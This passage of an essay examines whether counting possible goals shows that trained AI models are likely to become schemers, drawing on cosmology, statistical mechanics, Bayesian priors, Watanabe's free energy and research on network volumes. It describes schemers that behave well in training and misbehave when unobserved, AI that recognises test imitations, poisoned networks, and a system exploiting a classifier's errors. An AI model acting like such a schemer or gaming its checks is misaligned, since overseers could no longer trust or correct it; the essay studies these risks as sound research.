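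The philosopher John Roberts has proposed a version of the fine-tuning argument that needs no measure over the constants. Suppose we find a dart stuck in a blank wall. Its position is no evidence of whether someone aimed it. Then infrared goggles reveal a painted target, with the dart in the bull's-eye. That is good evidence of aim, even if we don't know how likely a careless throw was to land on each part of the wall. But we do need some idea of what a thrower would aim at, which is much harder to know about a creator of universes than about a darts player.

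Roberts's approach would not help someone counting AI goals, because he reasons from where a dart has already landed. Someone counting goals wants to predict where the dart will land, which requires probabilities for the different parts of the wall.

### Four weightings of one simple AI

The cosmologists were not discussing AI, but an invented example shows how their problem arises for AI goals. In this example, an AI will face three temptations to seize power, of sizes 1, 2 and 3, and will either resist or give in to each. It counts as safe if it resists all three.

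Suppose an AI will face three temptations, of sizes 1, 2 and 3, and is safe only if it resists all of them. There are eight patterns of resisting and giving in, so if we give each pattern equal weight, the probability that the AI is safe is 1/8. We could instead give equal weight to its possible goals. If these differ only in the smallest temptation that makes the AI give in (size 1, 2, 3 or none), there are four goals and the probability is 1/4.

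We could also write each goal as a short program and halve its weight for every binary digit in the program. In a language where the safe program, "never give in", is 0 and the other three are 10, 110 and 111, the safe program has half of the total weight.

Finally, we could count network settings. Suppose the AI has two parameters, each a whole number from −2 to 2, and gives in when their product times the size of the temptation is more than 2.5. In 17 of the 25 settings, the product is zero or less, so the AI never gives in. The other eight produce the three unsafe goals.

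| What gets the weight | Safe share | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours, equally | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Goals, equally | 25% | 75% |
| Programs, by length | 50% | 50% |
| Network settings, equally | 68% | 32% |

The AI and the definition of safety are the same in every row. The behaviours include odd patterns, such as resisting the largest temptation and giving in to the smallest, which none of the four goals would produce. The parameter count favours safety because many pairs of numbers multiply to zero or less, which matters only because of an arbitrary choice about how the parameters determine behaviour. If the AI resisted a temptation only when the product was more than 2.5, just two of the 25 settings (8%) would be safe.

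So the answer is not always reassuring when we count parameters or alarming when we count behaviours. Someone who says that most possible AIs are dangerous has to say whether they are assigning weight to parameters, behaviours or something else.

### The claim that nearly every measure agrees

In the comments on the May 2026 post, one reader replied that the choice of measure hardly matters, because friendly goals would be rare under almost any measure. The reader gave two examples. One was an idealised agent whose goal is picked at random, with more weight on goals that have short descriptions. The other was a gigantic network with every possible setting of its parameters. The reader thought some settings would make the network superintelligent, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would make it friendly. Making friendliness likely would require building a great deal of specific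 information into the measure.

The post's writer answered that this only moves the count from goals to measures. "Almost any measure" is itself a claim about the share of measures, so it needs a measure over measures. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, one of them friendly, and a measure assigns each goal a share, with the shares adding up to one. If we weight all such assignments equally, the friendly goal gets more than 1% in only about one measure in 23,000. If we instead combine the 999 unfriendly goals into a single category and weight all divisions between "friendly" and "unfriendly" equally, the friendly goal gets more than 1% in 99% of them. What holds for "nearly every measure" therefore depends on how one divides up the possibilities, just as the original count did.

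The reader's claim is stronger if it does not rely on counting measures. For a gas, Goldstein and Werndl rely instead on conditions that a reasonable measure should meet. Someone counting AI goals could similarly name the serious candidate measures, give a reason for each, and show that friendly goals are rare under all of them. The rejoinder about measures over measures would not apply to this argument. But the list would have to include measures shaped by training. These are the most likely to contain the specific information that the reader set aside, because developers train current models on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of information about what people want.

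The post makes a similar point with biology. Its writer guessed that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would give the animal legs, yet evolution produces legged animals easily. A claim about almost all such sequences can therefore be true and still be a very poor guide to which animals evolve. Nobody knows whether training selects for concern for humans as strongly as evolution can select for legs, so the example removes a reason for confidence in disaster but doesn't justify confidence in safety.

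The reader made up some figures on the spot as an illustration. They put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at one in 10<sup>9,999</sup>, then raised it to around 20% when starting from a network trained on human text, and to perhaps 50% after further training. The reader said that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the starting estimate.

Even that starting ratio, one in 10<sup>9,999</sup>, corresponds to only about 33,000 binary digits of information, because each digit halves the set of possibilities. That is about four kilobytes, or a page or two of plain text, and the files used to train a large network are far bigger. The ratio alone therefore cannot settle the matter, although the size of the files does not show that training extracts the right four kilobytes.

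People still have to make decisions when they have no single trusted measure. The reader made this point with a hypothetical bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity and costs one cent if it does not. Anyone who would take the bet must think survival is at least slightly probable. The writer agreed that a willingness to bet reveals something about probability, but would avoid bets at close to even odds. A range of probabilities seems reasonable when measures disagree. The range could be wide enough to justify precautions without supporting the claim that disaster is nearly certain.

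### Indifference about what does the explaining

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Michael Huemer argued that we should choose between measures by applying the principle of indifference only to the variables that explain the others. In the car example, speed explains how long the journey takes, so we should spread probability evenly over speeds. The chance that the car went faster than 45 kilometres per hour is then 1/2, not 1/3.

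Huemer also uses the rule to explain how people can learn from experience. Suppose a coin with an unknown bias lands heads ten times in a row. If we had started by treating every sequence of eleven tosses as equally probable, the chance of heads on the next toss would still be 1/2, however many heads we had seen. But the coin's bias explains the tosses, so under the rule we spread probability evenly over the possible biases instead, and the chance of heads on the next toss rises to 11/12.

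For inflation, Huemer's rule favours a measure defined at an early time, since early states of the universe explain later ones, but it doesn't specify how to describe the early state. In Ashtekar and Sloan's letter, inflation lasts long enough unless, at the bounce, the field's potential energy (the part that depends on its height in the bowl) is less than 1.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> of its total energy. If we spread probability evenly over that fraction, inflation is almost certain to last long enough. If we instead give equal probability to each factor of ten between 10<sup>−22</sup> and 1, the chance is only about one half. Both descriptions refer to the same moment, and Huemer's rule does not obviously favour either.

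For AI, the rule counts against spreading probability evenly over goals. The training data, the random starting parameters and the updates during training explain a network's final parameters, which in turn explain what it does. If the network has a goal, this process produced it, so the goal is one of the things to be explained. Weighting goals by program length has the same problem, unless training somehow tries short programs first.

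Carlsmith's restaurant example has a similar structure. Bob's tastes explain where he eats, so under Huemer's rule we would spread probability over his tastes rather than over the restaurants.

In training, the equivalent of Bob's tastes is whatever makes the process settle on one kind of goal rather than another. We could assign equal probabilities to hypotheses about this, but the result would again depend on how we divided them. If we list "training removes dangerous goals" and "training leaves them in place", each gets a probability of 1/2. If we split the second hypothesis into three, say according to whether the data, the rewards or the tests are faulty, the first gets only 1/4. However, we don't need to assume indifference for some of the variables that explain the result. For example, programmers choose the distribution from which the random starting parameters are drawn.

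## Using the probabilities that training itself assigns

The distribution of a network's random starting parameters gives every region of parameter space a definite probability without relying on the principle of indifference. Physicists have such a measure for a gas too, and as far as anyone can tell, the gas's motion takes it into large regions as often as their size suggests. Researchers have begun to test whether training likewise reaches regions as often as their starting probability suggests, but so far they have tested this only for behaviour on images and text, not for goals.

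### A count that gets generalisation wrong

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, by Belrose and Pope, parodies the counting argument by applying it to overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on inputs it has not seen. So there are "more" overfitting networks, and by the counting argument's logic SGD should select one. Before the rise of deep learning, many people did expect this of any model with more parameters than data points. A popular 2006 textbook illustrated the point with polynomials, since infinitely many of them pass exactly through a given set of points and almost all are terrible at predicting the next one.

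The parody's numbers come from an experiment in which Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is

19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup> ≈ 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>

The training set had only 992 problems. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> of the possible functions get all 992 right. Belrose and Pope found that the share of these that also get more than half of the other problems right was too small for high-precision software to compute. Logarithms give an estimate of one in 10<sup>185,000,000</sup>. The trained networks nevertheless learned to add pairs they had never seen. Wider networks also usually generalise better, although counting functions implies the opposite, since a larger network can represent more functions and nearly all of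 them are bad.

The computer scientist Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. They changed the loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, so that it rewarded a network for doing badly on a held-out set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but had a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The poisoned solutions usually lay close to the ordinary one in parameter space, so SGD avoids many bad networks even though the ordinary loss doesn't penalize poor performance on held-out examples.

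These results rule out the idea that SGD picks evenly among the functions that fit the data, but they are weaker evidence about schemers, as commenters on the essay pointed out. Researchers use SGD because it generalises well, and they have spent decades adding techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalties on large parameters. They also test each network on held-out data and discard the failures, but this doesn't remove schemers, because schemers pass the tests.

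### Counting settings instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs, or the settings of a network's parameters, that compute them. If the training data are points on a straight line, only one function is that line, while infinitely many others pass through the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But a great many programs compute the line, since adding comments or other material that has no effect to the shortest such program produces another one.

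Another commenter pictured a network as a computer file of one megabyte, or eight million binary digits. If a table of memorised answers fills half of the file, the other four million digits can be anything, which allows 2<sup>4,000,000</sup> files. If a program of 1,000 bytes solves the problem properly, it leaves 7,992,000 digits free, so it appears in 2<sup>3,992,000</sup> times as many files, a ratio of more than 10<sup>1,200,000</sup>. The files with the table may compute an enormous number of different functions, but the files with the short program vastly outnumber them, even though that program computes only one function. Giving every function equal weight is the same mistake as giving every macrostate of a gas equal weight.

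The two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests. Belrose accepts calculations that use the actual distribution of starting parameters, though she would not call them counting arguments, since they do not depend on indifference. Hubinger is willing to count over real parameter space but thinks nobody understands it well enough to do so. His reply therefore defends the form of the argument without establishing the premise it needs, that more parameter settings produce schemers than non-schemers. That premise is an empirical claim, as Belrose pointed out, and it could easily be false.

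### Counting and simplicity as one prior

Byrnes made a related reply among the later reviews of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He argues that counting and simplicity are two descriptions of one prior, the probabilities one starts with before seeing any evidence. If we count goals, there are many strings like "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus", but only one "the goal is helpfulness". The same prior can be described in terms of simplicity, because "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever random digits come after it can serve as the goal.

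The equivalence is easy to see with strings of n binary digits. A specification that fixes k of the digits leaves the other n − k free, so its share of all the strings is

2<sup>n−k</sup> / 2<sup>n</sup> = 2<sup>−k</sup>

Counting all the strings equally gives the same weights as halving a goal's weight for every digit. A short rule for addition therefore gets a large share of the weight, and the prior correctly favours generalisation.

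Whether this weighting favours schemers depends on lengths that nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network that pursues whatever goal is stored in a certain place takes 20 binary digits to specify, and that a network built around helpfulness takes 25. The first kind then has 32 times the weight of the second, and most of the goals it could have stored would be bad. But a schemer also has to work out when to behave. If the machinery for this takes another ten digits, the helpful network has 32 times the weight of the schemer.

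Byrnes notes that this prior ignores how long a program runs. Deception uses extra computation because the deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, so a "speed prior", which penalises slow programs, would give schemers less probability. He thinks this effect might be infinitesimal, though. He also warns against assuming that training finds the simplest goal that fits the training data and that this will be the intended one. If an AI can scheme, every goal fits the data, and the simplest goal (he suggests "blackness") would be nothing like what anyone wanted.

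### Carlsmith's defence of the hazy version

Belrose and Pope thought the parody also refuted Carlsmith's hazy counting argument, since there are just as obviously "lots of ways" to overfit. In the discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Carlsmith agreed that, by his reasoning, overfitting would have had a substantial probability before anyone had looked at the evidence, but he doesn't think that would have been unreasonable.

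Carlsmith illustrates this with more facts about Bob, who now lives in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob spent his free time last week playing golf. Counting the options would have led us to guess, wrongly, that he went to the cinema. Carlsmith isn't sure that this should much change our view of where Bob ate.

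A critic could say instead that SGD's success at generalising reveals a preference that also works against schemers. Carlsmith finds this more interesting but wants to know what the preference is for. It might be for networks that behave alike in training and in testing, but a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Or it might be for simplicity, and then the worry is that schemers can have simpler goals than non-schemers. (He considers that worry weak, partly because of all the extra thinking that scheming requires.)

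He also asks what his critics would use instead of indifference. If one of the 1,000 people in a town is a murderer, and we know nothing else, it seems right to give any particular resident a low probability of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to behave like a die. This is a fair objection to throwing out the principle entirely. But it doesn't help us decide whether schemers are like one resident or like 999 of them, so we still have to choose a measure.

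Matthew Barnett, another participant, took a position in between. He called the hazy argument weak evidence for scheming but objected to the words "no evidence" in the title. He thought a more plausible worry, which doesn't depend on a count, was that developers' data and methods might reward scheming AIs over honest ones.

Belrose and Pope give reasons for thinking that training disfavours schemers, and they put the probability of scheming emerging by itself at 0.1% or less. They argue that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning difficult. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle cue. Neither point seems strong enough to support such a low figure. A model that writes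 out its reasoning can build a long chain from short steps, and any competent language model already has to treat two requests differently when they differ only by the word "not".

Carlsmith says that good evidence about SGD's biases would quickly outweigh any conclusion drawn from counting possible goals. His critics agree, so experiments on training deserve more attention than the parody does.

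### Does training select by volume?

The proposal that comes closest to the physics of gases is the volume hypothesis. According to Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, it holds that, apart from the loss, the main influence on which network training produces is how much of parameter space each kind of network occupies. In its strongest form, the probability density of ending at the parameters θ is proportional to

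ρ(θ) × e<sup>−L(θ)</sup>

where ρ is the starting distribution and L is the total loss on the training data. Between two solutions with equal loss, only the room they take up would then matter. The optimiser's job would be to lower the loss, and the design of the network would do the rest by giving simple functions most of the room.

Scherlis and Belrose describe earlier work that supports this view. Chiang and colleagues, who put forward the volume hypothesis under that name, tested learning methods that don't use gradients. One of them, "Guess and Check", draws random parameters until it finds a network with a low enough training loss. On very simple tasks, the networks it found generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. If so, the steps that SGD takes cannot be the main reason for good generalisation on those tasks. Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with Bayesian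 inference and found evidence that SGD approximately samples functions from a Bayesian posterior, where the prior is each function's probability under random initialisation. Teney and colleagues found that networks with random parameters tend to compute very simple functions, which is also needed to explain why such sampling generalises well.

Scherlis and Belrose still think the strong form is probably false for real networks. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a training method that adds random noise at every step, would satisfy it in principle, but, as with ergodicity in physics, only after an unrealistically long time.

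Ordinary gradient descent can shrink the spread of starting points much more unevenly than the strong hypothesis implies. Suppose the loss is a bowl, ten times as steeply curved in one direction as in the other, and the starting points have a spread of one in both. After training for a time t, the spread in a direction with curvature h shrinks to e<sup>−ht</sup>. With curvatures of 1 and 10, the spread at t = 1 is about 8,100 times smaller in the steep direction than in the shallow one. Under the strong hypothesis, it should be only about 2.3 times smaller. Scherlis and Belrose therefore prefer a weaker version, which allows training to distort the distribution inside each low-loss region as long as each region's total probability matches its size.

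### Measuring the volume around a trained network

Guess and Check is impractical for large networks, so Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes instead. They measured how far a trained network's parameters can move in a straight line before its outputs change by an average KL divergence of more than 0.01 nats. (KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and a nat is its unit.) The points reachable this way without crossing the limit form the network's neighbourhood.

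Some neighbourhoods have infinite ordinary volume, which is the normalizability problem in a working network. In one set of images of handwritten digits, for example, certain pixels are never used, so the parameters attached to them can take any value without affecting the outputs. Scherlis and Belrose solve this problem by measuring the neighbourhood with the distribution used to draw the starting parameters, which has a total probability of one. The result is the probability that a randomly initialized network would already behave like the trained one.

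Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of a region in n dimensions by picking random directions, finding the distance r to the edge in each, and averaging r<sup>n</sup>. With 4,810 parameters, a direction that reaches 10% further counts 10<sup>199</sup> times as much, so a few rare directions can supply nearly all the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Simple estimates are therefore typically too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve them by sampling more often in directions where the loss seems to change slowly, which they identify from figures that popular training methods already record.

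| Network | Parameters | Inputs used to compare behaviour | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 4,810 | 773 images | The improved method finds much larger volumes |
| ConvNeXt image classifier | 3.4 million | 1,024 images | A poisoned network ends with a smaller volume than an ordinary one |
| Pythia language model | 31 million | 20 passages of text | The volume shrinks as training proceeds |

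Scherlis and Belrose put the probability of hitting the finished Pythia model's specific behaviour at about one in 10 to the power 360 million. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. The probability of hitting any model with an equally good score would be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

The comparison between the poisoned and ordinary classifiers is the most relevant result for the volume hypothesis. For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger volume, apparently because the poisoning was holding back its learning. Around step 30,000, its volume dropped below the ordinary network's, just as its results on the held-out and poisoned data diverged. Scherlis and Belrose also found a difference in volume when they used clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. They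 hope such methods might eventually help detect scheming.

Volume estimates are still a long way from giving the probability that training produces a schemer. The hypothesis predicts the poisoned network's smaller volume, but that result comes from one pair of networks, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They call the results "broadly consistent" with the hypothesis and want more research before anyone accepts or rejects a particular version. The volume around a finished network also differs from the probability that training will produce it. To estimate that probability, they suggest measuring the region of starting points that lead to a given behaviour after training, which is the quantity someone counting schemers would most want.

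### Behaviour on test data and goals

Even an exact volume of this kind would measure only behaviour on certain inputs, and two networks can agree closely on those inputs but have different goals. Suppose a network behaves exactly like the original except on one input in 10,000, where the KL divergence is 10 nats. The average is then 0.001 nats, well below the limit of 0.01. A schemer that misbehaved only rarely could therefore pass the same test as the harmless network it resembled, and the measurement would count both as one kind of network.

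Measuring goals would require inputs on which different goals lead to different actions. An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, mentioned in the later reviews of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, is a simple example. They trained an AI to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than to get the coin. When they moved the coin to random places in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the AI learned to go for the coin.

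One reviewer took this as evidence against goal counting, because astronomically many strange policies would also have fitted the new episodes and training produced none of them. Another participant was not persuaded, because on every version of the network prior he found reasonable, the unwanted ways of generalising vastly outweighed the wanted ones. The reviewer asked why that argument doesn't also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in many languages after learning to follow them in English. Replying that we can't derive the desired goal from what we know about training doesn't answer the question, since nobody can derive those successes either.

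The game does not settle the matter for schemers, though. The fix worked because the researchers knew when "go right" and "get the coin" call for different actions, and could include such cases in training. A schemer would reveal itself when it believes it can get away with something. Developers can try to imitate those situations, but an AI that recognizes the imitation will behave well.

Belrose and Pope would object to treating an AI's goals as separate from its behaviour. They reject what they call goal realism, the idea that an AI has a slot containing its true goal and a general-purpose engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. In their view, an AI learns many context-dependent habits, which people may describe as a goal. They imagine a hospital system that generates plans for operations and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. However many plans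 it considered, they would not expect it to blackmail administrators. They think it would be more likely to choose plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room forever.

Carlsmith answers that some human behaviour does seem to come from explicit goals, as when he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and that an AI might be goal-directed in the same way. But the measurement problem would remain even if Belrose and Pope were right, because a goal that is only a pattern of behaviour includes behaviour in situations that no test covers.

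### Watanabe's formula and the "entropic" pull

The forum writer who described an "entropic" pull towards random minds had a definite piece of mathematics in mind. In physics, a system at a fixed temperature T doesn't simply end up in the largest macrostate. The probability of a macrostate with energy E and phase-space volume V is proportional to

V × e<sup>−E/kT</sup> = e<sup>−F/kT</sup>

where F = E − TS is the free energy and S is Boltzmann's entropy, k log V. Gas molecules in a tall container spread out because there are more ways to be spread out, but gravity makes them denser at the bottom. In the writer's comparison, the number of possible minds corresponds to the entropy, and the pressure that training puts on behaviour corresponds to the energy. Pessimists expect the first to win and optimists the second.

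The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a version of this trade-off for statistical models. Let V(c) be the volume of parameters whose average loss is within c of the best nearby value. Scherlis and Belrose explain that for small c, this volume shrinks roughly as c<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is called the learning coefficient. A smaller λ therefore means a larger volume of parameters with close to the lowest loss. For example, take a model with two parameters, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is θ<sub>1</sub>² + θ<sub>2</sub>², the volume is πc. If the second parameter has no effect and the loss is just θ<sub>1</sub>², the volume is 4√c. When c is 0.0001, the second volume is about 127 times as large as the first.

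With n training examples, solutions whose average loss is worse by much more than 1/n become improbable, because their total loss is worse by much more than one. The volume that counts is therefore about V(1/n), or n<sup>−λ</sup>. Combining this with the loss gives the main terms of Watanabe's free energy for a region:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the average loss per example at the region's best point, and the region's probability is proportional to e<sup>−F</sup>. The first term is smaller for regions that fit the data better, and the second is smaller for regions with more volume. Fit matters more as the data grow, since n grows much faster than log n.

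The forum discussion did not spell out what the formula implies for schemers. If schemers and non-schemers score exactly the same in training, the first term is equal for both, and the result depends on λ alone. If schemers do even slightly worse, enough data will favour non-schemers. Suppose that λ is lower for schemers by 100, which favours them, but that the extra computation makes them do worse by 0.0001 per example. After a million examples, schemers are more probable by a factor of about e<sup>1,282</sup>. The two are equally probable at about 17 million examples, and at 100 million non-schemers are more probable by a factor of about e<sup>8,158</sup>. These figures are invented, and the formula applies only if training samples in a Bayesian way, which Scherlis and Belrose doubt. Still, it suggests that whether scheming worsens training performance at all may matter more than how many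 goals a schemer could have.

Nobody has measured λ for a goal. Even for ordinary behaviour, the measured value can depend on the method. Scherlis and Belrose found values close to half the number of parameters, as expected for a quadratic minimum, while other researchers have found lower values for the training loss.

The writer acknowledged that training may not follow this kind of distribution when its steps are very noisy, and later preferred to speak of a trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Another participant thought the comparison missed the main danger. The usual worry, on this view, is that the training signal itself is consistently but subtly wrong, as when developers reward a trading program for profit and it learns to manipulate the market. In the formula, such an error would be part of L, so more data would strengthen the pull towards the wrong behaviour.

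### If training were deterministic

One reply to the comparison came from a writer who had been describing the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. The writer said that MIRI's argument does not depend on randomness in training, and would be just as strong if training were completely deterministic and every run led to the same goal. People do not know which training setups lead to which goals, so the goal they get would still be a random draw from their point of view.

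This reply makes the argument a claim about ignorance rather than typicality, so the experiments on volume have less bearing on it. The reply is right that a process being predictable in principle is little comfort to people who cannot predict it. Even if we knew that training always finds the region with the smallest learning coefficient, we still might not know what goals an AI in that region would have.

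"We do not know which goal training will produce" is a weaker claim than "the goal is like a random draw from a vast space". Inferring the second from the first seems to require a principle of indifference, and the resulting probabilities then depend on how we divide up the space. A lock illustrates one way to make the inference without indifference over goals. Suppose the lock's owner chose a four-digit code with a random-number generator, and someone else types in a guess. The lock is deterministic, but we can be 99.99% sure that the guess will fail, because we know how the owner chose the code and that the guess was independent of it.

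Developers are in a somewhat different position, because they choose data and rewards that they expect to produce certain behaviour, see some of the results, and change what doesn't work. Their choices could still be mistaken. But to be nearly certain of a bad outcome, one has to believe that these choices have almost no connection with whether the resulting goals are good. The reply attributes a similar view to MIRI, that training will not tend to produce minds that behave as people want unless people learn much more about how to design it. That claim about what training does needs evidence of its own. The coin game provides a little evidence on both sides, since the first training setup produced the wrong goal and a minor change to the data corrected it.

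## Comparing past counts with what was later found

The coin game is a small, recent test of whether training follows a count of possible goals. Physicists drew conclusions from counts of possibilities long before that, and later observations have tested some of those conclusions. In 1734 Daniel Bernoulli argued that the planets' orbits were too closely aligned to be due to chance. In 1987 Steven Weinberg used the existence of observers to predict roughly how much energy empty space contains. Particle physicists at the time expected new particles because the alternative seemed to require an improbable coincidence.

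### Six planets near one plane

The Paris Academy of Sciences had offered a prize for explaining why the planets' orbits tilt away from the sun's equator, and by different amounts. Bernoulli shared the prize for his entry, *Physical and Astronomical Researches*, in which he first checked that there was something to explain. Among the six planets then known, the largest angle between any two orbits was 6°54′, between those of Mercury and the Earth. He calculated in three ways how likely the orbits would be to align this closely if they had been placed by chance.

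| What Bernoulli compared | Chance for each orbit | Orbits left to chance | Probability of the alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A band 6°54′ wide with the whole sphere | 1/17 | 5 | 1 in 1,419,857 |
| An angle of 6°54′ with the maximum of 90° | 1/13 | 5 | 1 in 371,293 |
| An angle of 7°30′ from the sun's equator with 90° | 1/12 | 6 | 1 in 2,985,984 |

The first two rows leave only five orbits to chance because the sixth fixes the plane for the others. Bernoulli preferred the band, though he thought the sun's equator would be the best reference if astronomers knew its position more precisely. He noted that these quite different methods gave fairly similar numbers, and that a considerably larger or smaller number would not have changed his conclusion.

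This was an early check on whether the conclusion depends on the choice of measure, and the conclusion still holds under a much bigger change. Today one would probably treat the directions of the orbits' axes as evenly distributed over a sphere. The share of axes within 6°54′ of a given one is then 1 − cos 6°54′, or about 1/138, and the probability for five orbits is about one in 50 billion. That is about 135,000 times smaller than the figure based on 1/13.

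Bernoulli's proposed cause was an atmosphere that turned with the sun and gradually pushed the planets towards the plane of its equator. Comets spend nearly all their time far outside such an atmosphere, so they should have kept almost random tilts. He averaged the tilts of 24 recorded comets and got 43°39′, close to the 45° one would expect if all angles were equally likely. Here the measure does matter. If the axes were spread evenly over a sphere, the average would be about 57°, and his comets would seem to lie closer to the planets' plane than chance predicts. (Three of his 24 entries also turned out to be the same comet, Halley's.)

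Bernoulli was right that the alignment had a physical cause but wrong about what it was. Astronomers now think the planets formed from a disc of gas and dust turning around the young sun, which explains why they orbit in the same plane and direction. Isaac Newton had attributed the same arrangement to an intelligent being. The tiny probability was a good reason to doubt chance, but it did not show whether Newton's explanation or a physical one was correct.

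### Weinberg's prediction

The cosmological constant measures the energy density of empty space, and a positive value makes the universe expand faster and faster. Weinberg (2005), in *Living in the Multiverse*, explains that known quantum effects alone would make it about 10<sup>56</sup> times larger than observations allow. Something must cancel almost all of this energy, and it seemed natural to assume the remainder was too small to detect.

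Weinberg's 1987 argument starts from the possibility that the cosmological constant varies across a multiverse. Where it exceeds a certain limit, space expands too fast for matter to gather into galaxies and stars, so nobody is there to measure it. Observers should therefore find a value below this limit, but they have no reason to expect one far below it. According to *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life* (2021), Weinberg's limit was about 100 times the value astronomers later measured.

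The limit depends on how dense matter was when the earliest known galaxies formed. *Predicting the Cosmological Constant from the Causal Entropic Principle* reports that Weinberg used galaxies from a time when distances in the universe were 5.5 times smaller than today. Astronomers have since found dwarf galaxies from a time when distances were about 11 times smaller. Density increases with the cube of this factor, so the limit rises eightfold.

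A limit alone doesn't give a probability. Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg, in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1998), supplied one by assuming that the number of observers is proportional to F(ρ), the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies when empty space has energy density ρ. If all values of ρ are equally likely beforehand, the probability density for what an observer measures is

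P(ρ) = F(ρ) / ∫ F(ρ′) dρ′

They assumed an even spread because the values that allow galaxies occupy an extremely narrow range compared with the energies typical of particle physics, and almost any smooth distribution looks flat over such a short range. A distribution that vanished or shot up at zero would be an exception, but they knew of nothing in physics that singles out zero. They compared this to temperatures in Antarctic ice. Nobody would expect the distribution of those temperatures to vanish or shoot up at zero degrees Fahrenheit, which has no significance for ice.

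They also said that their argument would not explain why the constant is so small if it turned out to be more than 100 times smaller than the average that observers measure. Soon afterwards, observations of exploding stars showed that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The energy density of empty space was found to be about 2.3 times that of matter today. Weinberg gives the probability of a value this small as 12% in the original calculation and 15.6% in his own later one, in which the median was 13.3 times the density of matter. The later figure falls to 7.2% if observers can arise where matter collapses on only half the length scale he assumed.

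So the measured value was on the low side, but not implausibly low. This is only modest support for a multiverse, as Martel and colleagues recognised, because astronomers can observe just one universe. The prediction was still more accurate than the expectation that the constant would be too small to detect.

Other ways of counting observers give much worse results, though, and they point to different problems. *The impact of the cosmological constant on past and future star formation* (Sorini, Peacock and Lombriser, 2024) keeps the even spread but assumes that the number of observers depends on how much matter eventually turns into stars, which falls only slowly as the constant rises. The median predicted value is then 539 times the measured one, and the chance of a value as small as ours is 0.5%.

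In *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda*, Starkman and Trotta instead find our value of the cosmological constant suspiciously large. They weight each universe by the greatest number of observations its inhabitants could ever make. With a smaller constant, observers can collect more energy and make more observations with each unit of it, because space ends up colder. When the constant is small, this weight is inversely proportional to it, so the total weight is infinite unless one sets a minimum value for the constant. With a minimum suggested by string theory, the chance of a constant at least as large as ours is about one in 100,000. If observers had appeared when the universe was a tenth of its present age, the chance would be about one in 2,000.

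Starkman and Trotta claim only that their weighting is no worse than the usual one. It does seem odd, because it treats a typical observer as one of the measurements made by a civilisation that saves its energy until the universe is nearly as cold as it will ever be. But they are right that physics does not determine what to count, and the dispute about inflation had the same problem.

The prediction also depends on which other features of the universe vary. *Is Our Universe Natural?* warns that the result can change dramatically if the size of the early density variations also varies, since larger variations allow galaxies to form despite a larger constant. If both can vary, *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle* puts the observed value of each about 100 times below its most likely value. *Anthropic prediction for Lambda and the Q catastrophe* defends the prediction. In Weinberg's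 summary of the defence, galaxy formation limits the constant divided by the cube of the size of the density variations, and the prediction for that ratio still holds.

### Naturalness and the Large Hadron Collider

Naturalness is the idea that a good theory should not depend on its numbers cancelling almost exactly by coincidence. The best-known case is the mass of the Higgs boson, which is 125 GeV (a proton's is about 1 GeV). The square of this mass is the sum of a starting value, which current theory does not predict, and a correction from the quantum effects of other particles. The correction is roughly 4% of the square of the highest energy at which current theory holds.

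| Current theory holds up to | Size of the correction (GeV²) | Multiple of the Higgs mass squared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GeV | 40,000 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 GeV | 4 million | 260 |
| 1 million GeV | 4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 2.6 million |
| The Planck scale, about 10<sup>19</sup> GeV | 6 × 10<sup>36</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>32</sup> |

If the theory held up to the Planck scale, the starting value would have to cancel the correction to about 32 decimal places. Physicists who call this improbable are in effect spreading probability over starting values about as large as the correction. They inferred that a new theory must replace it at around 1,000 GeV. The favourite candidate was supersymmetry, in which every known particle has a heavier partner whose effects cancel most of the correction. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was powerful enough to produce many such partners if their masses were near 1,000 GeV.

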